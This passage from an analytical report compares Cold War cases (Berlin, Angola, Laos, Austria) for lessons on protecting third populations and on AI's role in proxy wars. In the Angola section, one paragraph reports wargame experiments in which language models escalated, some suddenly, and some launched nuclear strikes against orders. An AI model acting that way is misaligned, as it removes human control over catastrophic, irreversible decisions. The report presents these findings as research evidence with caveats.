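The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Stalin first hinted at a retreat on 31 January, before the transit ban. He told an American journalist his terms for ending the blockade and left out his earlier demand about Berlin's currency. He may not have made up his mind until March, but by then the airlift had kept running through the winter. The lost trade probably gave him another reason to abandon a blockade that was no longer working, but it's hard to believe it would have been enough if the city had been close to collapse. When Soviet officials interfered with Berlin's traffic again in early 1950, the Western powers embargoed steel to East Germany. This disrupted East German production plans, but the harassment eased only briefly.

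Moscow lifted the blockade on 12 May 1949 in return for an end to the counter-blockade and a meeting of foreign ministers. The West German state was founded that month. The blockade had also helped turn American opinion in favour of a lasting commitment to Europe, and the North Atlantic Treaty, which created NATO, was signed in April 1949.

The airlift might not have outlasted a more stubborn opponent. In January 1949 planners assumed that the blockade would last two years or more. Factories had stopped making the main transport plane, accidents and wear were expected to take about two a month out of service, and by 1952 the airlift would have needed every one the US Air Force owned.

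### The ultimatum and the tripwire

In November 1958 Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the Western powers six months to withdraw their troops and let West Berlin become a demilitarised "free city". If they refused, he said, he would sign a peace treaty with East Germany and hand it control of the routes to Berlin, including the air routes. He let the deadline pass, then gave President Kennedy a new one in Vienna in June 1961.

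The threat was better designed than the blockade. Western governments did not recognise East Germany, so their drivers and pilots might have to choose between showing papers to its officials and forcing their way past them. Moscow could then say that any clash was East Germany's affair. The Soviet Union also now had nuclear weapons. West Berlin, however, had built up reserves of food and fuel meant to last about six months, roughly the time the airlift had taken to reach 5,000 tons a day.

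The Western garrison of about 12,000 soldiers could not have held the city against the Soviet divisions around it. It was a *tripwire force*, too small to win but placed where an attacker would have to kill or capture its members. Schelling wrote that what these troops could do was die, in a way that would make it very hard for their governments to let the matter end there. A promise made in Washington to defend Berlin might have been a bluff, but with American soldiers in the city, breaking it would have meant abandoning them.

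An invasion would have triggered the garrison's tripwire, but East German guards replacing Soviet ones at a checkpoint would not have, nor would a slow reduction in coal deliveries. The garrison protected West Berlin from seizure, but the city also needed its reserves and the air corridors to withstand a siege. The tripwire also put residents in danger, because if it had failed to deter an attack, the war would have started in their city.

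### The Wall

More than two and a half million people had left East Germany, Khrushchev's ally, since 1949. Many of them crossed into West Berlin and flew on to West Germany. On 13 August 1961 East German forces closed the border between the two halves of the city and began building the Wall.

Kennedy had promised to defend the Western garrison, its access to the city and the freedom of West Berliners, but not movement between East and West, and the Wall stood on ground that East Germany controlled. He sent 1,500 more troops along the autobahn to show that the route was still open, but he did not try to knock the Wall down. In private he said that a wall was a great deal better than a war. In October Khrushchev dropped his deadline. Later that month, American and Soviet tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie, a crossing point in the city centre, then withdrew.

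The Wall solved the problem that had made Berlin urgent for Moscow and left the West's declared interests intact, but it harmed Berliners. It divided families and cut off tens of thousands of East Berliners from their jobs in the West. West Berliners could not visit relatives on the other side until Christmas 1963, and at least 140 people died at the Wall before it opened in 1989. East Berliners lost most, and no Western promise had covered them. Two rivals can keep every commitment they have made to each other and still settle a dispute in a way that harms people those commitments leave out.

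### Bystanders, allies or the prize?

In June 1948 West Berliners were bystanders in that they lived under military occupation and had no say in the currency reform or the blockade, both of which foreign governments had chosen. Unlike most bystander populations, though, they lived in the place the powers were quarrelling over. By 1949 many Americans had come to see them as allies. Eisenhuth and Krause (2014), in *Inventing the ›Outpost of Freedom‹*, trace how these former enemies came to be regarded as heroic defenders of democracy. Most scholars credit the airlift with this change, but Eisenhuth and Krause look for its causes in politics and culture more broadly.

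Western leaders saved Berlin mainly for strategic reasons. Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary who pressed hardest to stay, wanted a West German state and an American commitment to Europe. Müller-Toovey and colleagues observe that he had no particular liking for Germans. A non-aligned country caught between the United States and China might have no foreign garrison, no treaty corridor and little symbolic value to either side. Berlin is therefore a favourable case, and other populations should not expect a rescue on that scale.

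### Food, power and computing

What a population imports affects how well resupply can protect it. Food can be stored, and people can eat less or barter for it, but electricity was harder for West Berlin to replace. Soviet officials could stop the supply from the East, and electricity could not be flown in, so the airlift had to bring coal for local power stations. This helps explain why coal made up two-thirds of the cargo. Gulf cities that rely on desalination plants for drinking water have a similar problem, since water is too heavy to fly in on the scale they need.

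Computing that a country rents from abroad is more like West Berlin's electricity than its food, because a foreign company can cut off an AI service remotely and the customer cannot stockpile it. There is also no obvious equivalent of the air corridors, which let the Western powers resupply the city unless the Soviet Union chose to stop them by force. The closest equivalent of Berlin's coal would be chips already in the country, AI models that run on them without the supplier's permission, and the electricity to power them. A second foreign supplier could also help, but it would need spare capacity and a reason to offer it. Even the American and British air forces, which had planes and a strong reason to use them, took half a year to meet Berlin's daily needs.

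## Angola, and what AI changes in proxy wars

The superpowers avoided shooting at each other over Berlin but armed others to fight in Angola, as the stability–instability paradox would suggest. Angolans had their own quarrels and might well have fought without outside help, but foreign troops and weapons turned a struggle between three local movements into one of the largest wars in Africa.

### Who backed whom

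In January 1975, after Portugal's dictatorship fell, three movements that had fought its colonial rule agreed to share power in an independent Angola. They were the Marxist MPLA, the FNLA, and Jonas Savimbi's UNITA. They never trusted one another, as Tufts University's *Angola* recounts, and the agreement soon collapsed. By July the MPLA had driven the FNLA out of the capital, Luanda. South Africa and Zaire then sent troops against the MPLA, and Cuba sent a much larger force to rescue it. With Cuban soldiers and Soviet support, the MPLA won the first phase of the war in 1976 and became the government. The FNLA fell apart, while UNITA fought on as a guerrilla force in the south and east.

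| Outside power | Side it backed | What it sent |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | MPLA | $4.8 billion in military aid from 1982 to 1986; up to 1,000 advisers |
| Cuba | MPLA | About 18,000 troops in the first intervention; up to 50,000 by the late 1980s |
| South Africa | FNLA and UNITA | 1,500 troops in 1975; about $160 million in aid over the 1980s |
| Zaire | FNLA | About 1,000 troops in 1975 |
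| United States | UNITA (and the FNLA in 1975) | Covert military aid from 1985; $45 million in 1989 and $80 million in 1990 |

The troop numbers for 1975 come from TheCollector's *The Angolan Civil War*, the Soviet total from the University of Central Arkansas' *Angola (1975-present)*, and most of the later figures from Weapons and Warfare, a military history website. All these figures are rough, because the patrons kept much of their aid secret.

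Soviet aid to Angola averaged $960 million a year in the mid-1980s, twelve times what Washington gave UNITA in 1990. Cuba sent some 370,000 soldiers and 50,000 civilians between 1979 and 1991, about 5 percent of the island's population, according to Chatham House's *Fidel Castro's Greatest Legacy in Africa Is in Angola* (2016). The dollar figures leave out what South Africa spent on its own army's campaigns, but they show why a government might like this kind of war, since arming a rebellion can cost much less than containing one.

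### Namibia's independence for Cuba's withdrawal

The war grew sharply after 1985 as both sides received more arms, including American Stinger anti-aircraft missiles for UNITA. In early 1988 the two sides fought around the town of Cuito Cuanavale, in what Chatham House describes as probably the largest battle on African soil since the Second World War. Each side claimed to have pushed the other back. The American diplomat Chester Crocker then mediated a ceasefire, which the governments signed in August.

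That December, South Africa, Angola and Cuba signed a wider agreement. South Africa would let neighbouring Namibia, which it ruled in defiance of the United Nations, become independent, and Cuba would withdraw its troops from Angola by mid-1991.

The people of Namibia were bystanders to this bargain, and their freedom was one of the things the governments traded. The UN Security Council had approved a plan for Namibian independence in 1978, but from the early 1980s Washington insisted that the Cubans leave Angola as part of any settlement, a condition Namibians had no power to meet. Their independence was useful as leverage because Angola and Cuba wanted it, partly to stop South Africa from using Namibia as a base for attacks on Angola. In Smetana and Ludvík's terms for coercion through third parties, this was closer to hostage-taking than to patron–client coercion. Namibia became independent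 in 1990, more than a decade after the Security Council approved the plan.

The agreement did much less for Angolans. UNITA was not a party to it, and both the fighting and American aid to UNITA continued. The Bicesse Accords of 1991 brought a ceasefire and a plan for elections under UN supervision. Savimbi lost the 1992 election, rejected the result and went back to war.

### Ten more years

UNITA bombarded the cities of Kuito, Malange and Huambo in 1993 and 1994. In Luanda, people armed with machetes and pistols went door to door killing anyone they took for a UNITA supporter. A new accord in 1994 led to four uneasy years, then the government attacked UNITA's strongholds and the war resumed.

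In this last phase, UNITA drove rural people into government-held cities to strain the government's ability to protect them. These civilians were instruments by the rough test of whether a plan would work without the people it harms, because an empty countryside would have put no pressure on the cities. Government soldiers killed Savimbi in February 2002, and UNITA signed a ceasefire six weeks later.

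Nobody knows how many Angolans died in the war. *Angola (1975–2002)*, a profile in a series on modern conflicts, reports 800,000 dead and nearly four million displaced. Tufts University lists estimates that differ partly because they count different things. A search of newspaper reports found 56,359 civilians killed by violence between 1961 and 2002. Another estimate, for 1975 to 2002, puts deaths in battle at about 160,000 soldiers and civilians, and deaths from the war's indirect effects at 1.34 million. If that is roughly right, about nine in ten deaths came from causes such as hunger and disease, which counts of battle deaths leave out.

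It seems likely that more Angolans died after the superpowers had made peace than while they were competing. The University of Central Arkansas puts the dead at 150,000 and the displaced at 1.2 million by August 1988, while Weapons and Warfare suggests up to 300,000 dead by September 1989. The United Nations estimated that 450,000 to 500,000 civilians died in the fifteen months after the election alone. Comparing these figures is risky because they were counted in different ways, and reporters and aid workers saw much more of the war in the 1990s than before.

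*Angola (1975–2002)* nonetheless describes the war as less intense after outside troops and support had gone. The historian Linda Heywood, quoted by Tufts University, called 1992 to 2002 the most sustained period of state and military violence. Both may be right, because large battles between regular armies became rarer while attacks on civilians became more common.

### Why the war outlasted its patrons

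According to Weapons and Warfare, UNITA could not have survived the 1980s without American and South African backing. By 1992 UNITA had an army and controlled much of the diamond trade, and the government had growing revenue from oil. A patron that stops sending money cannot easily take back the weapons and training it has already provided.

UN sanctions on its diamonds and the loss of its patrons did eventually weaken UNITA, but this took ten years. Ogutcu Fu contrasts Angola's three failed peace agreements with the first one in Mozambique, another former Portuguese colony with a civil war and foreign patrons. Mozambique's agreement ended the violence in 1992 with broad support from the outside powers that had intervened. Outside support cannot be the whole explanation, because Washington and Moscow had both backed Angola's Bicesse Accords. Mozambique's rebels also had no source of income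 comparable to Angola's diamonds.

A promise by two rivals to stop arming a country's factions would therefore protect its people best if made early, before the factions could fund themselves.

### What happens in other civil wars

Outside support is normal in civil wars. Erika Forsberg reports in Mason and Mitchell's *What Do We Know about Civil Wars* (2016) that about 75 percent of government-rebel pairings since 1975 have involved it. Han, in a working paper covering 1975 to 2017, finds that other states intervened in 145 of 187 civil wars, and on both sides in 66.

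To measure how a factor affects a war's length, researchers usually estimate how it changes the chance that an ongoing war will end in the next month or year. For example, a hypothetical war with a 2 percent chance of ending each month would last 50 months on average. If foreign aid halved that chance, the average would double to 100 months.

Regan (2002), in *Third-party Interventions and the Duration of Intrastate Conflicts*, applied this method to 150 conflicts between 1945 and 1999, 101 of which had outside intervention. On the whole, interventions lengthened wars, though they should have shortened them if they were a way of managing conflict. Balch-Lindsay and Enterline (2000), whose work Forsberg summarises, also found that insurgencies with outside support generally last longer. Forsberg adds that researchers have trouble testing such claims because so much of the support is secret.

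The causation might also run the other way. Long wars give foreign governments more time to get involved, and governments may choose to enter wars that already look hard to end. *External interventions and the duration of civil wars* addressed this by estimating how likely intervention was in each war and using that estimate in place of whether intervention occurred. It still found longer wars where intervention was more likely, and contrasted this result with earlier studies. This makes it harder to dismiss the link as an accident of timing, although the result depends on how well the estimates predict intervention.

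How long a civil war lasts also depends on what the outsiders want. In *Blocking Resolution*, Cunningham (2010) used data on the goals of every intervention in a civil war since the Second World War and found that wars lasted substantially longer when a foreign state came in with an agenda separate from those of the people fighting. Such a state is one more party that has to approve a settlement, and it has less reason to approve one because it suffers less from the war. Han finds that wars last longest when the states backing the two sides were already rivals.

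*Competitive intervention and its consequences for civil wars* (Anderson, 2016) uses Angola as a case study for a theory of why civil wars last longer when outside powers back both sides. Patrons who fear being drawn into a fight with each other often care more about not losing than about winning. A patron will then send enough to save its client from defeat, but may hold back what the client needs to win, in case the rival escalates. If both patrons do this, the caution that keeps them from fighting each other can prolong the war for the people whose country they are using.

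Diplomacy, by contrast, can shorten civil wars. Regan and Aydin (2005), in *Diplomacy and Other Forms of Intervention in Civil Wars*, found that mediation dramatically reduced their expected length, and that economic interventions could also shorten them once the analysis accounted for diplomacy. Grouping all kinds of intervention together hides these effects.

### The patron's trouble with its client

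A government that fights through a proxy must put up with the proxy's own aims. *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations* (Salehyan, 2010) treats the arrangement as what economists call a principal–agent relationship, in which one party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent). The government avoids fighting its rival directly, and the proxy may know the country and the work better. In exchange, the government gives up some control over its foreign policy.

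In Angola, allies on both sides acted independently of the superpowers that backed them. According to Chatham House, Moscow's ally Cuba intervened unilaterally in 1975, committing thousands of troops without waiting for Moscow to send them. Savimbi went back to war in 1992 against the wishes of the United States, which had armed him. Washington could threaten to abandon him, but the threat had little force because he could raise money by selling diamonds.

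The same problem affects how rebels treat civilians. Salehyan, Siroky and Wood (2014), in *External Rebel Sponsorship and Civilian Abuse*, argue that rebels who depend on local people for food and money have a reason to treat them decently, and that foreign money removes it. A patron may give them another reason if it objects to atrocities and can punish them, which the authors expected of democracies and states with strong human rights lobbies. Using data on foreign support and rebel attacks on civilians, they found that the type of patron did influence how its client behaved. They also argue that rebels with several patrons are harder to restrain, since no single patron can do it alone.

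Mehrl's doctoral thesis finds that forms of support giving the sponsor more control over the rebels were associated with more combat deaths, while forms giving it less control were associated with more rebel violence against civilians. Neither kind of support was associated with increases in both. A sponsor that controls its rebels tightly may therefore spare civilians some abuse while making the fighting deadlier.

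In the 1990s, UNITA's income did not depend on local goodwill, and it no longer had an important patron to answer to. Its growing brutality is what we would expect from Salehyan and colleagues' argument, though so little is known about abuses in the 1980s that the change may look larger than it was.

Angola resembles a US–China deadlock in that each superpower wanted to weaken the other without fighting it, but the resemblance is weaker in other ways. Moscow and Washington had long armed foreign rebels, whereas China has rarely done so since the Cold War. The United States and China have put pressure on each other mainly through trade and technology. The end of Portuguese rule also left Angola with three armies and no established government, and few countries are that open to outside intervention.

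### Could AI turn a proxy war into a great-power war?

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, ask whether AI makes smaller wars more likely to end in a war between great powers. Their model of direct escalation multiplies four terms:

*risk of great-power war = rate of smaller conflicts × share that draw in great powers on opposing sides × share of those that create pressure to escalate × (1 − share of those in which de-escalation succeeds)*

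Kempkey and colleagues do not put numbers into it, but a few invented ones can illustrate it. Suppose there are 100 conflicts, great powers take opposing sides in 20 percent of them, half of those become dangerous, and diplomats calm 99 percent of the dangerous ones. The expected number of great-power wars is 100 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.1. If the diplomats' success rate slips from 99 to 98 percent, that number doubles to 0.2. Great powers would have to take opposing sides in twice as many conflicts to cause the same increase. So when de-escalation usually works, a small drop in its success rate can greatly increase the risk of a great-power war.

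None of the dozens of Cold War proxy wars became a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union, but that doesn't prove the risk was low. If there were, say, 40 such wars and each carried an independent 7 percent risk, the chance of getting through them all would still be about one in eighteen. Kempkey and colleagues believe that the danger was high and that governments managed it, sometimes only barely. They cite a study of 58 cases in which great powers had committed themselves to defending allies, where the commitment failed to prevent escalation 41.4 percent of the time. They also cite the 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American early-warning systems between 1977 and 1984. These are poor evidence for this argument because proxy wars did not cause them, although a false alarm during a proxy war could have been more dangerous than one at a quieter time.

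In their view, the danger stayed under control because of habits and conditions that AI may weaken. Leaders had hours to decide and could use lines of communication built up over decades. They also recognised each other's nuclear red lines. A client's actions did not automatically count as its patron's, so the other superpower could choose not to respond.

Autonomous weapons could leave people less time to decide. A system that finds and attacks targets faster than people can check them might hit a rival's advisers or ships by mistake, and the rival's systems might respond before anyone had worked out what had happened. False AI-generated images and reports could make the mistake harder to sort out.

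Experiments with language models give some support to the worry about leaving such decisions to machines. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which five models played national decision-makers in a simulated world. All five escalated to some degree, at times suddenly, and most produced rare cases of violent or nuclear escalation. In a 2025 experiment with twelve newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against orders. The models in both experiments were far less capable than today's, and nobody had trained them to run a crisis. The results show that such failures can happen, but they are little evidence of how often they would happen in a real command centre.

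Kempkey and colleagues write that autonomous systems erode the deniability that once helped patrons avoid confronting each other, but later write that AI makes involvement cheaper and *more* deniable. Either could be true, depending on how the client gets the technology. Russia's Lancet attack drones contain processing modules from the American company Nvidia, but nobody concludes that Washington is arming Russia, because a commercial chip is weak evidence of who is behind a weapon. But if a client's targeting software runs on its patron's computers, the patron is taking part in every strike, and its rival may find out.

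Targeting software run as a remote service would also give a patron more control over its client. Washington could not recall a Stinger missile once UNITA had it, but a patron could switch off a targeting service from abroad. Because the patron could do more to stop abuses, it would have less excuse for allowing them. It would not have this control over software that runs on a chip inside a weapon it has already delivered.

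Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that proxies can keep a conflict limited. Russia worked through local forces in eastern Ukraine from 2014 to 2022, and the larger confrontation with NATO came only when it switched to an open invasion. They add that AI could also improve early warning and communication in a crisis. They still conclude that AI is "somewhat likely" to increase the danger through proxy wars, though the increase may be small, and they are more confident of its direction than its size.

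They also describe a slower route, in which many small wars poison relations between great powers even if none of them escalates. This route depends partly on how easily one patron can replace another. Three military governments in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, expelled French forces and turned to Russian paramilitaries. Cheap drones and autonomous systems may let a new patron take over with far fewer people and much less equipment. Cuba needed tens of thousands of soldiers to keep the MPLA in power. If a future patron can do the same with a few hundred technicians, one of the main limits on proxy wars will weaken.

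None of this measures the harm to the people who live where the war is fought. Kempkey and colleagues set direct harm aside as already well established, because their subject is catastrophe on a larger scale. Their model of direct escalation counts Angola as a success, since it never led to a war between the superpowers. Slack and deniability helped prevent that war, but they also made it easier for the patrons to keep backing the one in Angola. A protection designed only to prevent escalation could leave a population like Angola's no safer.

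### Wars as trial grounds

Besides weakening a rival, a patron can now use a proxy war to test weapons against an enemy who is trying to defeat them, which no test range can fully reproduce, and to collect data for improving AI systems. The evidence that this is happening comes overwhelmingly from Ukraine.

Two systems used in the Ukraine war are fairly well documented. Modules in Russia's Lancet drones recognise targets near the end of the flight. Ukraine's Avengers system uses machine vision to search drone footage and was flagging about 12,000 Russian targets a week in September 2024, according to a Ukrainian deputy defence minister. That figure comes from the system's owner and counts everything flagged, whether or not it was correctly identified or hit. Kempkey and colleagues add that the war has cut development times from years to months, and that neither side had fielded fully autonomous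 swarms.

Much of what people describe as AI spreading from Ukraine is ordinary drones and the knowledge of how to use them. Kempkey and colleagues cite an estimate that about four-fifths of the critical electronics in Russian drones come from China. North Korea has promised up to 12,000 workers for a Russian drone factory, and Iran has used lessons from Ukraine to improve systems that it later gave to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. These exchanges could also spread AI, but a cheap drone can follow a programmed route without it. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, but Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that criminal groups have so far gained human skill from war zones, not AI.

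The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is weaker evidence still. Pakistan flew Chinese-made fighters, and its claims to have shot down Indian aircraft, including French-made ones, were excellent publicity for Chinese arms. A buyer might learn something about the jets and their missiles from the fighting, but it does not show that either country was testing AI for a patron. Kempkey and colleagues instead cite the rivalry for its alliances, saying that India and Pakistan now have opposing great-power patrons for the first time. That is hard to reconcile with 1971, when Moscow backed India in its war with Pakistan while Washington and Beijing favoured Pakistan.

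Sudan's civil war has many foreign backers but no documented use of AI. At least six foreign states have given material support to the sides, and a proposed Russian naval base at Port Sudan would put Russian and American ships close together in the Red Sea. Drones are common in the war, but they don't by themselves show that AI is in use, because a person watching a camera feed can fly a drone and choose its targets. Kempkey and colleagues offer no evidence about the software, which they would need to call Sudan a trial ground for AI.

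Civilians in these wars also differ in how far they are bystanders. Ukraine's government is fighting for its own territory and has chosen to develop AI weapons to do so, while India and Pakistan were fighting each other. Ukrainian, Indian and Pakistani civilians deserve protection, but they are not bystanders to somebody else's dispute. Sudan's civilians are much closer to being bystanders, because they had no say in the struggle between the army and the paramilitary force or in what foreign governments hope to gain from it. Sudan's war is also the most like Angola's of the three, partly because a natural resource, gold, helps pay for the fighting.

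It is uncertain whether trials like these make a great-power war more likely. Fear of falling behind could drive each rival to match what the other has shown in battle, and arms races are most dangerous between states that are already rivals, such as the United States and China. But Kempkey and colleagues note that cheap drones in Ukraine have made massed armoured attacks ruinously expensive, and weapons that favour the defender tend to make war less tempting. Military spending on AI may not amount to an arms race, and much of it might have happened without any particular war.

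For the people living there, the more immediate worry is that a war is useful for testing weapons only while the fighting continues. A patron that is learning from a war has one more reason to let it continue, as long as its side isn't losing. There is no good evidence that any government has prolonged a war to collect data, and most weapons can be tested against enemy soldiers alone. But software meant to tell fighters from civilians has to be tried where both are present. Anyone who tried it in somebody else's war would need civilians there, and would learn how often it was wrong through mistakes that harmed them.

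## Laos, Austria and Latin America: Cold War treaties to keep third countries out

The outside powers in Angola agreed to withdraw their troops only after thirteen years of war. Elsewhere, governments used treaties to keep the Cold War rivals out. Austria ended a four-power occupation in 1955 by promising to stay neutral, and fourteen states agreed in 1962 that Laos would be neutral. In 1967 Latin American governments banned nuclear weapons from their region and asked the nuclear powers to respect the ban. Austria stayed at peace and Latin America has no nuclear weapons, but Laos became one of the most heavily bombed countries in history.

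| | Austria | Laos | Latin America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year agreed | 1955 | 1962 | 1967 |
| What had to stay out | Foreign bases and military alliances | Foreign troops and military alliances | Nuclear weapons |
| Who made promises | Austria and the four occupying powers | Laos and thirteen other states | The region's governments and, in separate protocols, outside powers |
| Who inspected | Nobody | India, Canada and Poland | The International Atomic Energy Agency and a regional body |

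### Laos: what each side gave up

In 1961 Laos had three rival armies. The United States supplied a right-wing faction, while Soviet planes flew supplies to the communist Pathet Lao and to a neutralist force then allied with it. After American attempts to build an anti-communist state failed, President Kennedy considered sending combat troops but settled for a neutral Laos. His chief negotiator, Averell Harriman, wanted the country to be a buffer between Vietnam and Thailand, according to Benson's *The Unraveling of the 1962 Geneva Accords*.

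After fourteen months of talks in Geneva, the United States, the Soviet Union, China, both Vietnams and other governments signed a declaration on Laos on 23 July 1962. Foreign troops had to leave by 7 October, and Laos could import only the arms it needed for its own defence. The country's three factions were to share a government under a neutralist prince, Souvanna Phouma.

The superpowers gave up little. *N.Z. Troops On Way Home* (The Press, 1962) reported that the United States began to withdraw its 800 military advisers in September. The Soviet Union ended its airlift by December. North Vietnam had much more to lose, because it was sending men and weapons to South Vietnam through eastern Laos, along what became known as the Ho Chi Minh Trail. Harriman had told Souvanna in 1961 that closing this route was a major American aim. To keep its promise, North Vietnam would have had to cut its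 own supply line during a war. American officials expected it to leave some troops behind.

### Who could check

The inspectors came from Canada (an American ally), Poland (a Soviet ally) and non-aligned India. They needed the factions' cooperation to go anywhere, and the Pathet Lao would not let them into its territory without prior approval. The Polish delegate blocked permanent inspection posts at sensitive points. Canada suggested mobile teams to make surprise visits, but the Indian and Polish representatives obstructed this too, according to the Government of Canada's *International Commission for Supervision and Control*.

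Shortly before the deadline, an American intelligence estimate, *SNIE 58-6-62* (1962), noted that the inspectors had been able to watch only 15 North Vietnamese leave. The Canadian account says more than 7,000 stayed. Country Studies' *Renewed Strains*, part of an American reference series, puts the number at 10,000.

The United States also secretly breached the Geneva agreement. The CIA had organised people from the hill tribes into irregular forces before the agreement, and because the North Vietnamese had stayed, Washington decided to keep supplying these forces and to leave Thai advisers with them, though at first on a smaller scale and only for defence. Some other American aid had a stronger legal basis because Souvanna, as prime minister, had asked for military supplies and for help feeding about 140,000 refugees. Air America, an airline the CIA secretly owned, delivered much of this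 aid.

The Pathet Lao's leader, Prince Souphanouvong, complained in January 1963 that American-chartered planes were supplying anti-communist outposts without the coalition's approval. He wanted the inspectors to supervise the flights. The request was reasonable, but his own side was keeping the same inspectors out of its territory.

The coalition broke down that spring. Gunmen killed a neutralist commander's closest aide in February and the foreign minister in April, and the Pathet Lao's ministers left the capital. Souvanna kept them on the cabinet list, appointed acting ministers to do their work and told them they were welcome to return.

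### Why everyone kept up the appearance

Almost everyone gained something by pretending that Laos was still neutral. Souvanna hoped to keep his country out of the Vietnam War as much as possible, so he did not press North Vietnam about its troops. North Vietnam could use the trail while denying that it had an army in Laos, which gave the Americans less of an excuse to send their own. Harriman had wanted the United States to keep a clean record so that the communists would be blamed if the agreement failed, and an openly declared American war would have lost that advantage.

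Country Studies' *The Secret War* describes an informal arrangement that Harriman and his deputy reached with Georgi Pushkin, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, during the Geneva talks. The Soviet Union would not feel obliged to respond on North Vietnam's behalf as long as the United States did not *technically* violate the Geneva agreement. American military pilots therefore wore civilian clothes, and the armed forces took their names off the rosters. The secrecy could work even if Moscow knew about the pilots, because Moscow only needed to be able to act as if it did not.

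Most signatories violated the agreement almost at once, but Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of July 19* credits it with preventing an open war in Laos between forces backed by the two superpowers. Washington later tried and failed to negotiate a replacement with Moscow's help, according to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1964–1968, Volume XXVIII, Laos*. The Soviet Union either could not persuade North Vietnam or did not want to use its influence to try. As in Angola, two patrons could restrain themselves more easily than they could restrain an ally with its own reasons to fight.

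The outcome was terrible for people in Laos. *Laos at War* (2025) dates the "Secret War" from the 1962 agreement to a peace settlement in 1973. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How the Laos War Transformed the CIA* calls the war the largest covert operation in American history, in a country with fewer people than Los Angeles. *Undercover Armies* (Ahern, 2009), the CIA's own history, calls it surrogate warfare.

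American aircraft dropped more than two million tons of bombs on Laos, according to *Kennedy and Khrushchev Agree on Neutrality for Laos*. The usual count is about 580,000 sorties between 1964 and 1973, or one every eight minutes for nine years. Many of the bombs scattered bomblets. Tens of millions of these failed to explode, and farmers and children still set them off. A Lao government survey found that unexploded weapons had killed or injured about 50,000 people by 2008, some 20,000 of them after the bombing ended.

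The pretence that Laos was neutral probably made the bombing easier to sustain, because the US government did not have to defend in public a war it denied fighting. But without that pretence, American and North Vietnamese divisions might have fought across the whole country, which could have been worse.

A US–China deadlock could turn out as it did in Laos if a third state allied with one of them needed a neighbour's territory for its own war. Laos is a less useful guide where there is no such war and the rivals compete mainly for markets and influence.

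### Austria: ending an occupation

Britain, France, the United States and the Soviet Union occupied Austria from 1945 and discussed a treaty in some 400 meetings, according to Austria in USA's *The U.S. and the Making of the Austrian State Treaty (1946–1955)*. Austrians wanted the occupiers gone, but Western governments feared that communists would try to seize power once the troops left, and Moscow delayed a treaty as long as it found its troops in Austria useful.

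Moscow changed its mind because West Germany was about to join NATO. Drawing on Soviet archives, Mueller argues in *A Good Example of Peaceful Coexistence?* that Nikita Khrushchev, then emerging as Soviet leader, wanted above all to stop western Austria from joining too. CIA director Allen Dulles told the National Security Council that the Soviet offer was not a bluff, according to a 1992 article in *Mitteilungen des Österreichischen Staatsarchivs*. Washington had little enthusiasm for neutrality but accepted it as a condition for ending the occupation, according to Austria in USA's *Austrians as Cold War Mediators*.

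Austrian leaders promised Moscow in April 1955 that their country would become neutral. On 15 May, Austria and the four occupying powers signed the State Treaty, which restored Austria's independence. The treaty did not mention neutrality because the Western powers insisted that neutrality be Austria's own choice. The Austrian parliament passed the neutrality law on 26 October, after the occupying troops had left.

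Moscow gave up its zone and the businesses it had seized there, most of which had started to lose money. In return Austria agreed to pay $152 million and deliver ten million tons of oil, though it ended up sending only six million. Soviet troops in Hungary were supposed to protect the supply lines to the Austrian zone, so leaving Austria would have removed Moscow's legal grounds for keeping them there. But the day before the State Treaty was signed, the Soviet Union and its allies signed the Warsaw Pact, which provided new grounds.

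The Western powers could no longer move troops and supplies between West Germany and Italy through western Austria. Transports between NATO headquarters in Munich and Verona had to make a long detour, which NATO could tolerate, but North Vietnam had no comparable way around Laos.

### Three tests of Austrian neutrality

The first test came in 1956, when Soviet troops crushed an uprising in neighbouring Hungary. Austria's new army had only just taken in its first conscripts, and some units lacked ammunition, but the defence ministry ordered troops to fire on Soviet forces if they crossed the border. *From Non-alignment to Neutrality* (Gehler, 2005) describes how carefully the government avoided giving Moscow a pretext. It closed off the border area, let military attachés from the great powers inspect it, and disarmed and interned Hungarian fighters who crossed. Apart from a few minor violations,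 Soviet troops stayed on their side of the border.

These inspections were improvised because the settlement had created no inspectors. Austria usually managed without them because it was an open country with a free press. In July 1958, during a crisis in Lebanon, the United States flew about 100 military transport planes to Turkey over the Austrian region of Tyrol, although Austria had agreed to only 32. People could see the planes from the ground, and the local Communist Party gave newspapers an air-traffic report that put the number even higher.

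Austria's foreign minister lodged an official protest but privately assured the Americans that it wasn't a real one. The flights continued for two more days. The United States then announced that it would respect Austrian airspace in future, but declined to apologise formally. The Soviet Union sent its own protest. When the Americans left Lebanon that October, Austria permitted the return flights after the UN General Assembly had authorised the withdrawal. Austria's neutrality did not stop the United States from violating its airspace, but it made the violation embarrassing, and obeying the rule was only a small inconvenience to the Americans.

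Ten years later, during the invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968, Soviet planes repeatedly flew over Austria to take reconnaissance photographs. The Soviet ambassador expressed regret and blamed technical problems, but the flights continued for days, and Austria could not have stopped them by force.

Sending troops would have been a much bigger breach, and neither side had a good reason to do it in peacetime. If one side had moved in, the other could have done the same, and both would have been back where they were before 1955, with worse reputations. Both also wanted Austria to look like a success. Khrushchev used it as an example to tempt other countries out of the Western camp, while the Kennedy administration hoped it would draw Eastern Europeans toward the West.

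Austrian neutrality reduced the rivals' reasons to move in during peacetime, but there is little sign that it would have protected anyone in a general war. In a 1965 Hungarian war game that Mueller describes, Warsaw Pact planners assumed that NATO would enter Austria first. Hungarian troops would then knock Austria out of the war within six days, and two 500-kiloton Soviet nuclear weapons would destroy all or most of Vienna.

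### What neutrality cost Austria

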